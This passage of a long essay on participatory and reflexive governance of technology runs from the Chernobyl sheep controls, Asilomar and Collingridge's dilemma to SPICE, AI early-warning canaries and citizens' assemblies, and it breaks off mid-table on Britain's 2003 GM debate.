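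Durant (2008) objected that Wynne had replaced a difference in knowledge between experts and the public with a difference in character, in which only the public reflects on itself. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) replied that his critics had misread him. His original paper did allow that scientists can examine their own assumptions, though he suspected they do so mainly when criticism forces them to.

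Relations improved when farmers began helping the teams that measured their sheep and discussing the results with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly about what they didn't know, but never regained their trust in central government. Specialists eventually calculated that the people who ate the most lamb received a dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual benchmark of 1. The Food Standards Agency consulted farmers and the meat trade and lifted the last controls in June 2012, ending 26 years of restrictions.

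### Asilomar and Cambridge

Scientists in Cumbria had to respond to an accident that had already happened. Molecular biologists in the 1970s had more time because they raised the alarm about their own work. Recombinant DNA techniques let researchers combine genes from different organisms, and they worried that they might give a harmless bacterium a gene that caused cancer or resistance to antibiotics. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called for a voluntary pause in some experiments, and most researchers complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to continue.

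The scientists who met at Asilomar proposed matching laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 their recommendations became the basis of federal guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health. People still cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves, and the scientists deserve some of that praise because they stopped promising work before anyone was hurt. But nearly everyone at the meeting was a life scientist, and people who lived near the laboratories had no part in it. The organisers also set aside ethical questions and biological weapons.

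On the evening that the federal guidelines came out, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The city then set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members were residents rather than molecular biologists. The board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their plans, and held public debates between supporters of competing safety rules. If it could not agree on rules that the city council would accept, the city might ban the research.

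The members let the research proceed and did not try to replace the scientists' assessment with their own, but they called for a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The council passed these recommendations into law in February 1977.

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Cambridge, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Almost entirely life scientists | Residents, who questioned scientists |
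| Main question | How to do the research safely | Whether and how it could go ahead in the city |
| Result | The basis for federal guidelines | A city law with extra inspection |

The board is good evidence that people without specialist training can learn enough to make a workable decision on a technical subject, but weaker evidence that their decision made anyone safer. The research turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, and federal officials soon relaxed their own guidelines, so the extra inspections may have prevented little harm.

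Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and *Issues in Science and Technology* credits public participation with building the necessary trust. Local control at least did not drive the industry away. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies in any case. Bloomington, Indiana, also drew up local rules but did not become a similar centre.

### How far expertise extends

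If sheep farmers and city residents can contribute to technical decisions, it is unclear how far participation should extend. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called this the "Problem of Extension". They thought their fellow sociologists had shown why certified scientists should not decide alone, but had given no grounds for excluding anyone.

Collins and Evans judged expertise by experience instead of certificates. They regarded the Cumbrian farmers as experts without diplomas, and disliked the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that everyone has expertise. The farmers had "contributory expertise", meaning they knew enough to add something to the work itself. A shopkeeper in the same village did not have it, and neither did a distinguished physicist who knew nothing about sheep or soil. Collins and Evans would treat the physicist as an ordinary citizen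 on this subject.

Collins and Evans also described "interactional expertise", which is enough knowledge to hold a useful conversation with specialists but not to do their work. The ministry's scientists needed this to learn from the farmers but seemed unwilling to acquire it. Collins and Evans suggested that a sympathetic scientist could have put the farmers' case in terms that officials would recognise.

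Citizens without such expertise keep their political rights, including the right to vote on whether to have a nuclear industry, but their votes don't change how caesium behaves in peat. Collins and Evans gave the example of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where local politics influenced what scientists concluded about the structure of the brain, but nobody thinks the scientists should have consulted the city's politicians about it.

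An essay in *Nature* shows what can go wrong without such a distinction. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa questioned whether drugs had been proved to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies, and pointed to scientists who called the drugs poisonous. He was right that some scientists dissented, but wrong for all practical purposes. A government that gives every doubt equal weight may withhold a treatment that works.

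In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, disagreed with this account of why the public should take part. She argued that participation also makes powerful institutions answer for their decisions, whether or not the participants know anything the experts don't. Wynne made a related objection in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). He argued that Collins and Evans assumed everyone already agreed on the technical question, when public disputes are often about what the question should be. In Cumbria, officials asked when lamb would fall below the limit, while farmers asked how their farms could survive until then.

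Both objections are sound, but they don't defeat the central claim. Residents can demand reasons from a laboratory without being experts in genetics, and they can insist on a different question even if they couldn't answer it as well as the experts could. The harder problem for Collins and Evans is deciding which fields count as expertise. They exclude astrology but admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to draw that line, beyond appealing to the outlook of Western science. An official could exploit that gap to exclude an awkward group.

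### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff set out her own approach in another essay of 2003, *Technologies of Humility*. By "technologies" she meant methods and habits of thought. Risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis concentrate on what experts can predict and tend to neglect the rest, so she wanted to supplement them with four questions about any project that would change society. Wynne's account of the sheep restrictions gives an idea of what each might have revealed:

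| Question | Jasanoff's term | What it might have revealed in Cumbria |
|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | Framing | The ban protected consumers, but nobody had planned for keeping the farms alive |
| Who will be hurt? | Vulnerability | Hill farmers had little spare grass and few other ways to earn a living |
| Who benefits? | Distribution | Lowland farmers bought contaminated lambs cheaply and resold them at a profit once they were clean |
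| How can we know? | Learning | The ministry could produce no measurements of caesium on the high fells from before Chernobyl |

None of these answers required anyone to estimate a probability, and experts could have found most of them by talking to farmers for an afternoon. The second and third concern people whom an average would hide, a problem Beck also found in the German report on lead.

The four questions are better at exposing neglected harms than at settling what to do about them. A regulator who learns that hill farmers will suffer and consumers will be safer still has to decide how much hardship the protection justifies. The regulator could also answer all four questions alone, as a formality, so their value depends largely on whether the people affected can give their own answers.

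### Expertise about AI

AI complicates the dispute because even specialists often cannot explain why a system behaves as it does. In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler distinguish three kinds of opacity. Under strategic opacity, a company keeps a system's workings secret, perhaps to protect its users' data or to avoid regulation. Under expert opacity, specialists can understand the system but most people cannot. Under true opacity, even the system's developers cannot fully explain it.

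Each kind calls for a different response. A law can require a company to disclose what it has kept secret, and a person with interactional expertise can explain a technical result to a jury or a parliamentary committee. True opacity is harder to address because even experts cannot explain the system. Buhmann and Fieseler argue that people can understand such systems only gradually, by observing them in use as well as studying their design.

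This gives some users a role like that of the sheep farmers. A nurse might notice that a diagnostic tool fails when a ward is short of staff, a condition its developers may never have tested. But the nurse's experience would be little help in judging whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. To assess that risk, a government needs people who understand both models and weapons. Collins and Evans's point about physicists applies here too, since a researcher who trains language models has no special knowledge of viruses or labour markets.

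The history of lie detectors shows the danger of trusting public enthusiasm over technical evidence. Scientists repeatedly questioned whether the polygraph worked, and American courts largely kept its results out of trials, but employers used it anyway. A 1983 government report estimated that organisations outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year to job applicants. Facial recognition has a similar history. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms, it found that almost all of them made far more false matches for some groups than for others. Police forces bought such systems without any regulation, and several Black men were wrongly arrested. Technical tests could reveal the unequal error rates, but they could not determine whether the police should accept any risk of arresting an innocent person to find more suspects.

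Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. The survey of toxicologists suggests that, on average, they might judge their products safer than outsiders would, even if they are honest. Ignoring them would be foolish, since outsiders often lack access to the models. A better response is to give independent specialists enough access to check the company experts' findings, and to ask those experts for evidence as well as conclusions.

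Specialists also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Respondents gave 2047 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for being able to automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the gap of almost 70 years is hard to explain. Experts' answers about an unfamiliar future, like the public's, can evidently depend on how the question is asked.

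Such disagreement makes it unwise to defer to any one expert, but it doesn't make every opinion equally good. Researchers can still show that a particular safeguard fails or that a model can carry out a particular attack. Their authority is strongest on questions they can test, like these, and much weaker on forecasts about a whole society.

Authority to decide which risks are acceptable is separate from expertise in estimating them. Two researchers who agree that a project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to proceed, as the business customer and the security researcher did over releasing a model. Their training is a reason to take their estimate seriously, but it does not give them a greater right than a nurse or a sheep farmer to decide whether to proceed.

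In practice the two kinds of question often overlap. When a tester decides how much evidence is enough to call a model safe, the decision looks technical, but it also determines who will suffer if the tester is wrong. Specialists are usually the first to notice this choice, so they have a duty to point it out. If they don't, the people at risk may never learn that there was a choice they could dispute.

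## How reflexive governance works

Disputing a choice about a technology is useful only while the choice can still be changed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why these disputes often come too late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

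Collingridge used the motor car as his example. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Road-builders could get rid of the dust, but the commission could not foresee congested cities or suburbs where nobody can buy food without driving. By the time these effects were obvious, millions of people had chosen homes and jobs that they could reach only by car.

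People can ease the dilemma by learning about a technology's effects sooner or by keeping the technology easy to change for longer. Most later writers have concentrated on learning sooner, while Collingridge put more effort into keeping technologies easy to change.

### Keeping mistakes cheap

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that people who write about innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by finding errors. He assumed that decision-makers would make mistakes, and asked how soon they would discover them and how much it would cost to correct them (the "control cost").

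Suppose a country expects to need a certain amount of new electricity capacity over ten years. It can build one large plant for £1,000 million, or add ten small plants, one a year, for £110 million each. The large plant is cheaper if the country needs all the power. But if demand grows only half as much as expected, the country can stop after five small plants. With these invented figures, the costs are:

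| | Demand grows as forecast | Demand grows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | £1,000 million | £1,000 million |
| Small plants | £1,100 million | £550 million |

Choosing small plants wastes £100 million if the forecast is right, while choosing the large plant wastes £450 million if it is wrong. The small plants are cheaper on average when the chance of slow growth is above about 18 per cent. They are the better choice by Collingridge's reasoning even if nobody can estimate that chance, because the worst mistake costs less and planners can notice it year by year.

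Planners often do the opposite because of what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". They fear blackouts more than idle power stations, so they forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Plentiful electricity then encourages people to use more, which makes the forecast look right. Collingridge found similar inflexibility in high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times and needed heavy investment before anyone could learn much from using them. Competition adds to the problem because rivals race to improve a design they already share and stop looking for alternatives.

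An organisation that adopts an AI system can apply the same reasoning. Keeping some staff who can still do the work allows it to stop using the system when a fault appears. If it has dismissed the whole department, living with the fault may cost less than correcting it.

Flexibility can cost money, as the extra £100 million shows, and Genus and Stirling accept that Collingridge's preference for small steps fits poorly with problems like climate change, which may need fast and very large changes. Small steps also give little protection when the first mistake is irreversible. Collingridge answered that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid publishing any AI model's weights, however useful the model and however small the danger. It works better as a reason to demand strong evidence before an irreversible step than as a ban on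 all such steps.

### Five strategies

Collingridge described the qualities a good decision should have, but said little about how to choose the people who would make it. Voß and colleagues describe the process more fully, as five strategies. They note that organisations usually arrive at such methods by struggling with a particular problem rather than by reading theory. To illustrate each strategy, suppose a government wants to replace the gas boilers in the country's homes.

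**Integrated knowledge production** brings together people who know different parts of a problem, such as why homes still use gas. Engineers know how efficient heat pumps are, installers know which old houses leak heat, and tenants know that their landlords won't pay for insulation. By working together instead of submitting separate reports, they should end up with a description of the problem that none of them could have written alone.

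**Experimentation and adaptive strategy** means treating the plan as a guess and testing it. For example, one town installs heat pumps while another pipes hot water from a central plant. Officials decide beforehand what they will measure and which results would make them stop. They expect to revise the plan based on how the trials work in practice.

For the **anticipation of long-term effects**, the participants work through how each option might play out over several decades. They may notice that as households leave the gas network, those who remain would have to pay for all the pipes, and that many of them would be too poor to switch. The participants list side effects to watch for and choices to keep open, without having to predict which effects will occur.

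**Shared goal-setting** starts with conflicting aims. The climate ministry wants lower emissions, the finance ministry wants low costs, and residents want warm homes without fan noise. Voß and colleagues describe a modest and an ambitious version of this strategy for energy policy. In the modest version, each ministry considers all the official goals instead of only its own. In the ambitious version, people can add goals, such as acceptable appearance or democratic participation in supplying energy. In both versions, participants argue about the trade-offs and settle on goals that stand until the next review.

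The government also needs **shared implementation**, because it doesn't own the boilers. Landlords, installers, councils and the electricity company each control part of the change and can delay it. They compare their plans, look for clashes and adjust until the plans fit together. If the electricity company learns which streets will switch first, it can strengthen the cables there in time.

Voß and colleagues later added a sixth requirement, that the forum should match the extent of the problem. For example, a town can decide where to put a heating plant, but not how to pay for a national gas network that is losing customers.

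An expert agency could gather wider knowledge, run trials and draw up scenarios without giving up any control over the decision. Shared goal-setting departs further from technocratic risk management because it lets other people revise the agency's goals. It is also the easiest strategy for an agency to leave out while still calling its work adaptive.

It is hard to tell whether the strategies produce better results. Voß and colleagues would judge them by whether the process was open to diverse views on an equal footing, and whether people changed how they defined the problem and how they worked. They decline to use fixed targets, such as the cuts in greenhouse gases that governments agreed at Kyoto in 1997, because the targets may be wrong and a reflexive process should be free to change them. But a government could pass their test while emissions rose and heating bills doubled. Publishing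 results measured against each of the rival goals would be safer, because people who disagree about the aim could at least see what happened.

### The efficacy paradox

Each strategy brings in more people and more considerations, which makes it harder to decide anything. Voß and colleagues call this the efficacy paradox. A government that ignores most of its plan's side effects is likely to cause new problems, but if it tries to consider all of them, it may never act. Opening up, Stirling's term for bringing out several defensible options, therefore has to be combined with closing down on a choice.

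They distinguish four ways of combining the two:

| Type | What happens | In the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving with blinkers | Officials never open up the problem | The ministry subsidises heat pumps and discovers the overloaded cables later |
| Erosion of strategic capabilities | Nobody closes the discussion | Working groups keep adding concerns while households buy new gas boilers |
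| Sequential opening and closing | A period of exploration ends in one strategy | After a year of hearings, the government chooses heat pumps and sets a date to review them |
| Exploring experiments | Exploration ends in several strategies at once | Different towns try different systems and compare the side effects |

Voß and colleagues recommend the last two approaches, sequential closing and parallel experiments. Sequential closing gives everyone one plan to work with, but that plan can still fail in a way nobody foresaw. Parallel experiments protect against this because another approach is already running, though they cost more and work only if the options can exist side by side. Towns can heat their homes differently, for example, but a country can't run two incompatible policies on whether to allow a particular pathogen experiment, since an accident in one laboratory could affect everyone.

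A government can also reconsider one part of the problem at a time, perhaps first the causes, then the goals, and then the measures. This makes the discussion more manageable, although a new understanding of the causes will usually call the goals into question as well. Voß and colleagues call the balancing "more of an art than a science" and offer no way to calculate when a discussion has gone on long enough.

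This gap is serious because every year of hearings about boilers is another year of burning gas, and companies that profit from gas have a reason to ask for more hearings. Their opponents can also abuse the process by declaring the discussion finished as soon as they have heard what they want. Setting the closing date and the reasons for reopening before anyone knows who will win would make both tactics harder. The negotiators over American drinking water did roughly this when they set a date for reconsidering their provisional limit.

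### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

In Britain, research funders tried to build this loop into research before the research produced a technology. *Developing a framework of responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes four parts of the approach. **Anticipation** means exploring what a line of research might lead to, including unintended effects. **Inclusion** means hearing from the public and groups outside the project. **Reflexivity** means that researchers and funders examine their own purposes and assumptions. **Responsiveness** means that they change the direction or pace of the work based on what they learn.

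Responsiveness matters most, because without it anticipation, reflection and deliberation produce only reports. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, also insists that people should be able to question the purposes of research as well as its products. Safety reviews usually take those purposes for granted.

Stilgoe and colleagues developed the framework partly through Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), one of the first large research projects on climate engineering. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the stratosphere. The SPICE researchers wanted to know whether people could do the same deliberately. They studied suitable particles, modelled the effects on the climate, and planned a field test of a way to deliver the particles. A balloon at a disused airfield in Norfolk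 would hold up a one-kilometre hose, through which they would spray a small amount of water. A working system would have to reach an altitude of about 20 kilometres.

The water could not affect the climate, so an ordinary risk assessment would have found little to worry about beyond a falling balloon. But the test made sense only as a step towards a technology that might change the weather for people all over the world. The public research councils that funded SPICE therefore made the test pass a stage gate, a point at which a project has to satisfy set criteria before it continues. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, an independent panel judged the team's answers and advised the councils on whether the test should go ahead, and on what conditions. The panel met in June 2011 and considered five criteria:

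| Criterion | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| The team had identified the test's risks and made them acceptable | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team had a plan to explain clearly what the project was and what it was for | More work needed |
| The team had described possible uses and impacts, and arranged to review them | More work needed |
| The team had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

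The test therefore met the two criteria that a conventional regulator would have examined but fell short on the others. In September 2011, a few weeks before the planned launch, the councils postponed it so that the team could do more work on those. At about the same time, more than 50 campaigning organisations called for its cancellation because they feared that research on climate engineering would weaken the effort to cut emissions.

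In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, announced that the team had cancelled the test. He gave two main reasons: no international rules existed for field tests of climate engineering, and two people involved in the project had applied to patent a similar delivery system before the project began. Most of the team had learned of the application only about a year into the work, and it raised the possibility that somebody would profit from technology that the researchers had presented as the subject of a public-interest study. The laboratory work and the modelling continued.

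The panel delayed the launch but did not stop the test, and none of its five criteria mentioned patents. During the delay, the researchers concluded that they should not proceed. Without a stage gate, they might have reached the same view once the patent became known, but the balloon would probably have flown by then. Stilgoe and colleagues, who wrote the fullest account, were close to the events because they worked alongside the project.

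A defender of expert control could object that the country lost some useful engineering data over a harmless spray of water. Public opinion partly supports this objection. In workshops on SPICE run by Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, almost all the participants were willing to let the test happen, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. The panel would presumably reply that the test's safety had never been the difficulty. Both positions are reasonable. The choice between them depends on how likely a small test is to commit people to a larger programme, and nobody had good evidence about that in 2011.

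The stage gate also came after the councils had chosen to fund SPICE, including the balloon, so the panel could impose conditions on the test but could not ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Still, one of the funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, adopted a version of the framework for its research in general in 2013. That comes closer to second-order reflexivity than cancelling one test, because the council changed how it treats later projects.

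### Who controls the loop

Whoever organises a reflexive process chooses the participants and the questions, and can use both to protect an interest. In a well-studied example, the Dutch government in 2001 adopted transition management, a method that René Kemp, one of Voß's co-authors, had helped devise. Small groups called transition arenas agree on a long-term vision and then try out ways to reach it. The government later put its energy programme under a task force led by the head of Shell in the Netherlands. Florian Kern and Adrian Smith, who studied the programme, warned in 2008 that the established energy industry might capture it and weaken its ambition to restructure the energy system.

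Involving Shell made some sense, because it knew a great deal about energy and could obstruct a plan it had no part in. But a firm that earns most of its money from oil and gas is an odd choice to lead a discussion about replacing them. In *The politics of reflexive governance* (2011), Voß and Basil Bornemann compared transition management with adaptive management, a similar approach to managing ecosystems. They found that both designs focused on how people learn together and paid little attention to conflict and unequal power.

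Genus and Stirling make the same complaint about responsible innovation, arguing that European research policy tends to treat innovation as good in itself. They say officials begin with a technology that established companies favour, then look for social problems it might solve. A schools ministry working this way would ask how to introduce AI tutors responsibly. If it began with the pupils, it would ask what would most help those falling behind, and might decide to hire more teachers. Public discussion of how to introduce the tutors could be open and thorough without ever considering what would help those pupils most.

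Control over expertise can have the same effect. Collingridge pointed out that rich organisations can pay for more research than their critics, that a few experts may dominate a field, and that secrecy rules can protect important claims from challenge. He called the dominance of a few experts the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead from the 1930s, whose laboratory the lead industry funded. Regulators relied on Kehoe's findings to decide what exposure was safe, and the limit turned out to be wrong.

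These writers suggest several safeguards. Voß and colleagues want rules and moderators that let weaker participants speak on equal terms. Genus and Stirling want organisers to bring out disagreements among specialists instead of pressing the specialists towards consensus. Collingridge went further and imagined interest groups that shared power, each with a veto.

A veto would protect a weak group from a plan that harms it, but it would protect Shell just as well, and established companies gain the most when nothing changes. Paying for critics to do their own research seems a better use of Collingridge's argument, because it corrects an imbalance without letting anyone block a decision. It would also help if someone other than the likely beneficiary set the agenda and appointed the chair. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that neither Collingridge nor his successors have explained how to decide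 who counts as affected. The people a technology will harm are often hard to identify while the technology is still easy to change, so the Collingridge dilemma also applies to choosing participants.

Genus and Stirling's most useful proposal is to hold people responsible for how they make a decision, since it is hard to blame them for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Decision-makers can answer now for whether they listened to critics, kept alternatives available and made their decision easy to reverse. This partly addresses Beck's complaint that nobody answers for hazards to which many people contributed, because each contributor has something definite to account for before the harm occurs.

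### Early warnings for AI

AI makes the Collingridge dilemma harder because companies can release a new model to millions of people within days. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed gaining time by identifying "canaries", early technical advances which suggest that a much larger change may be near. The term comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Surveys that ask experts when machines will reach some level of ability often use ambiguous questions, and the respondents have no training in forecasting. The surveys also can't show why experts disagree or what to watch for in the meantime. Projects that track progress in AI record many advances but don't identify which ones matter most.

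The method has three steps. First, experts choose an event that would change society and list the milestones on the way to it. Then they work together to draw a diagram of which milestones depend on which others. Finally, the milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

Suppose that in 2021 a labour ministry had wanted a warning of AI systems that could do most office work unsupervised. Its experts might have listed five milestones, with these dependencies:

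| Milestone | Depends on | Milestones it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting its own mistakes | – | 3 |
| Keeping track of a task for days | – | 2 |
| Preparing a company's accounts | Both of the above | 0 |
| Running a project | Both of the above | 0 |
| Settling customers' complaints | Correcting its own mistakes | 0 |

The ability to correct mistakes supports the most milestones, so it is the best canary, or early warning sign. An AI system that could do this reliably might not replace any workers immediately, but it would be evidence that AI could soon do several kinds of work. The ministry could then convene a public discussion about retraining or taxation while there was still time to act on it.

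That last step distinguishes canaries from the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, which call only for the company's own staff to act. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a canary to prompt participatory technology assessment, in which citizens help judge a technology and influence its direction. They wanted experts to identify the developments worth discussing so that citizens, whose time and attention are limited, could concentrate on those. They also warned against consultations that merely help legitimise a technology its backers have already decided on.

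Cremer and Whittlestone presented the method as a prototype. One weakness is that it assumes abilities arrive in sequence. Their example is neural networks with many layers, which led to rapid progress in recognising images, translating text and understanding speech. But developers have since improved many abilities together by training larger general-purpose models. If a model learns to correct its mistakes and prepare accounts in the same few months, the canary gives hardly any warning.

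A company may also reach a milestone months before anyone outside knows. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally before it told the public what the model could do. A regulator could require companies to report when a model reaches an agreed milestone in testing, whether or not they plan to release it. And experts choose both the event and the milestones, so they could overlook a change that matters more to other people. An office cleaner, for example, might care more about AI that schedules shifts than about AI that prepares accounts. Letting citizens help choose the events would take little effort and would involve them before the experts have framed the problem.

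Even an accurate warning may achieve nothing if no one has to respond to it. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that researchers have not worked out how to give participatory assessments influence in representative democracies. The SPICE panel had influence because it advised funders who could withhold permission for the test. A canary would need a similar link to a decision-maker, such as a law requiring a minister to hold an assessment when a milestone is reported and reply to it by a set date.

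### When a company revises its own rules

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its promise that it would pause even if competitors did not. The revision is a test of how far the loop already operates in AI.

Voß and colleagues distinguish between analysing a problem, setting goals and choosing measures, and the revision changed Anthropic's approach to all three. Anthropic had focused mainly on the danger from its own models, but now gave more weight to what less careful developers might do. It had aimed to keep risk within a limit regardless of what other developers did, so it also changed this goal and accepted a level of risk that depends partly on their actions. The new measures included outside review of some of its risk reports.

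It is fair to call Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause a change of aims. By making the promise, the company had also told everyone else how much danger it would refuse to impose on them, and withdrawing it changed what they could expect. Anthropic could reply, with some justification, that it has always aimed for advanced AI to arrive safely and came to think the promise would fail as a means to that end.

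Reflexive governance can lead to less caution, as it did in this episode. Anthropic examined its assumptions, found one that it considered mistaken, published its reasons and loosened a limit on itself. The cause was competition, which Collingridge had identified as something that makes people less able to change course. Anthropic adapted to the competition, which may have been the best choice open to a single firm. A government or an agreement among the companies could have tried to reduce the competition instead.

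The revision also lacked shared goal-setting. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause on its own authority, and people outside the company had no formal part in the decision. The SPICE team, by contrast, had to satisfy an outside panel before its funders would let it spray water from a hose. Anthropic's new policy also did not address whether the company should be building such models at all.

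## How a deliberative forum on technology works

A deliberative forum could let people outside a company like Anthropic take part in decisions such as dropping its promise to pause. The most elaborate kind is the citizens' assembly, which usually meets over several weekends.

### From remit to official response

Suppose a government asks an assembly of 100 people for advice on GM crops. It begins by writing the remit, the question the assembly has to answer. If the remit is "How can farmers grow GM crops safely?", members can discuss the distance between fields but not whether the country needs the crops. "Should farmers grow GM crops?" would allow that discussion, and "How should the country grow its food?" would let members compare GM crops with other kinds of farming. Writing the remit gives the government more power over framing than anyone will have later. The government also sets the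 budget and the number of meetings, which limit how much members can cover.

The organisers then choose the members. They might write to 10,000 random addresses and get 400 volunteers. Drawing 100 of these names at random would over-represent the groups most likely to volunteer, so the organisers use a stratified lottery, which draws from each group according to its share of the population. Suppose 30 per cent of adults have a degree, but 240 of the 400 volunteers do. The organisers draw 30 of the 240 graduates and 70 of the 160 other volunteers. A graduate volunteer then has a 1-in-8 chance of a place, and a non-graduate volunteer has a 7-in-16 chance, which is three and a half times as high.

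Real lotteries balance several characteristics at once, such as age, gender, ethnicity and region, and the organisers choose which ones. An assembly that matches the population on all of these could still contain no farmers. The lottery also can't correct for whatever made 9,600 households ignore the letter. Payment and childcare help people who are short of time or money, but probably not people who distrust the government.

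Members receive a briefing before the first meeting. If a briefing on crops opens with yields and food safety, members will probably think about those before they ask who owns the seed. Organisers often ask an advisory board of people with opposing views to check the text. Organisers also choose the expert witnesses, and a panel can look balanced while leaving out part of the issue. For example, two geneticists who disagree about cross-pollination may tell members nothing about farm incomes. Members gain some control over how the issue is framed if they can call their own witnesses.

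Much of the discussion takes place at small tables, each with a facilitator who encourages quiet members and stops anyone from dominating. Facilitators also decide when people have gone off topic. This can be hard to judge, because a comment that seems irrelevant, such as one about the power of supermarkets, may reveal what the members really disagree about.

Someone then has to turn the discussion into recommendations, and a small change of wording can greatly change the meaning. For example, "Some of us would accept GM maize if organic farmers were compensated" might become "The assembly supports GM maize, with compensation." If staff write the draft, members need time to correct it. Members then vote, and the organisers should publish the vote counts, because a minister ought to treat a recommendation that passed by 52 to 48 differently from one that passed by 95 to 5.

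Most assemblies only advise, so once they have reported, ministers can adopt the recommendations they like and ignore the others. Ministers find it harder to pick and choose if they have promised in advance to answer every recommendation, with reasons, by a set date.

### Smaller panels and deliberative polls

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, began holding consensus conferences in 1987. For each one, a panel of about 15 citizens spent two weekends preparing, wrote its own questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them in public. This gave the panel more control over how the issue was framed than most citizens' assemblies have, although the board still chose the topic. After hearing the experts, the panel wrote a report that all its members could accept.

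The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what a population would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the same questionnaire again, without being asked to agree on anything.

| | Consensus conference | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
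|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 15 | 50 to 200 | Up to a few hundred |
| Output | An agreed report | Recommendations, usually with votes | Individual opinions before and after |
| Measuring opinion change | Rarely part of the design | Sometimes, by survey | Central to the design, sometimes with a control group |
| Who writes the questions | Mostly the panel | Mostly the sponsor | The researchers |

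A forum's size affects how accurately it can measure public opinion and how its members can work together. If half of a random sample of 300 people support GM crops, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. For a sample of 15 it is about 25 points, so a consensus conference's conclusions are very weak evidence of how many people in the country would agree with them. But 15 people can question a witness closely and write a report together, which a group of 300 cannot do.

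### Three reasons for holding a forum

How to judge a forum depends on the reason for holding it. Stirling distinguishes three reasons, which are close to those the National Academies gave for broad participation. The **substantive** reason is that the forum should lead to a better decision. The **instrumental** reason is that it should help achieve an outcome somebody already wants, such as public acceptance of a decision ministers have made. The **normative** reason is that people have a right to take part, whatever the outcome.

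Suppose an assembly on GM crops persuades the government to abandon the crops. A minister who had hoped the assembly would calm the opposition would call it a failure. Someone who wanted a better decision would ask whether members had found a harm or an alternative that officials had missed. Someone who cared about the right to take part would ask who had been able to speak and whether the government had listened.

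Campaigners, like officials, can have instrumental reasons for wanting a forum. They may demand one because they expect it to take their side. Seeking acceptance is not always wrong. A council with good grounds for building a flood barrier still needs the cooperation of the people who live beside it. But it should tell them that it has already decided to build the barrier and wants their views only on how, because letting them think the decision is still open would deceive them.

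### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 Britain held a public debate on GM crops, one of the largest on any technology anywhere. The organisers did not decide what would count as success until late in the planning. Campaigners had been destroying GM crops in government field trials, and the BSE crisis had damaged trust in official science. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body that included people from different sides of the dispute, recommended a national debate. The government agreed and also ordered an economic study and the science review on which Stirling served.

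Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). An independent board, with members from across the range of opinion on GM farming, oversaw the debate. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to learn how ordinary citizens would frame the issue. Eight of the workshops were with people who had not been active on it. The organisers used the results to plan the debate and prepare its materials.

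The main debate, called "GM Nation?", lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six large meetings. Councils and other organisations held about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. In all, around 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires on paper or through the website.

Anyone could attend these meetings, so the organisers expected them to attract people who already had strong views. For comparison, they recruited 77 people from a broad range of backgrounds, in ten groups that each met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, members looked into GM crops on their own and kept diaries.

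The evaluators later commissioned a national survey as well. The three sources gave quite different impressions:

| Who answered | How they came to take part | Number | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
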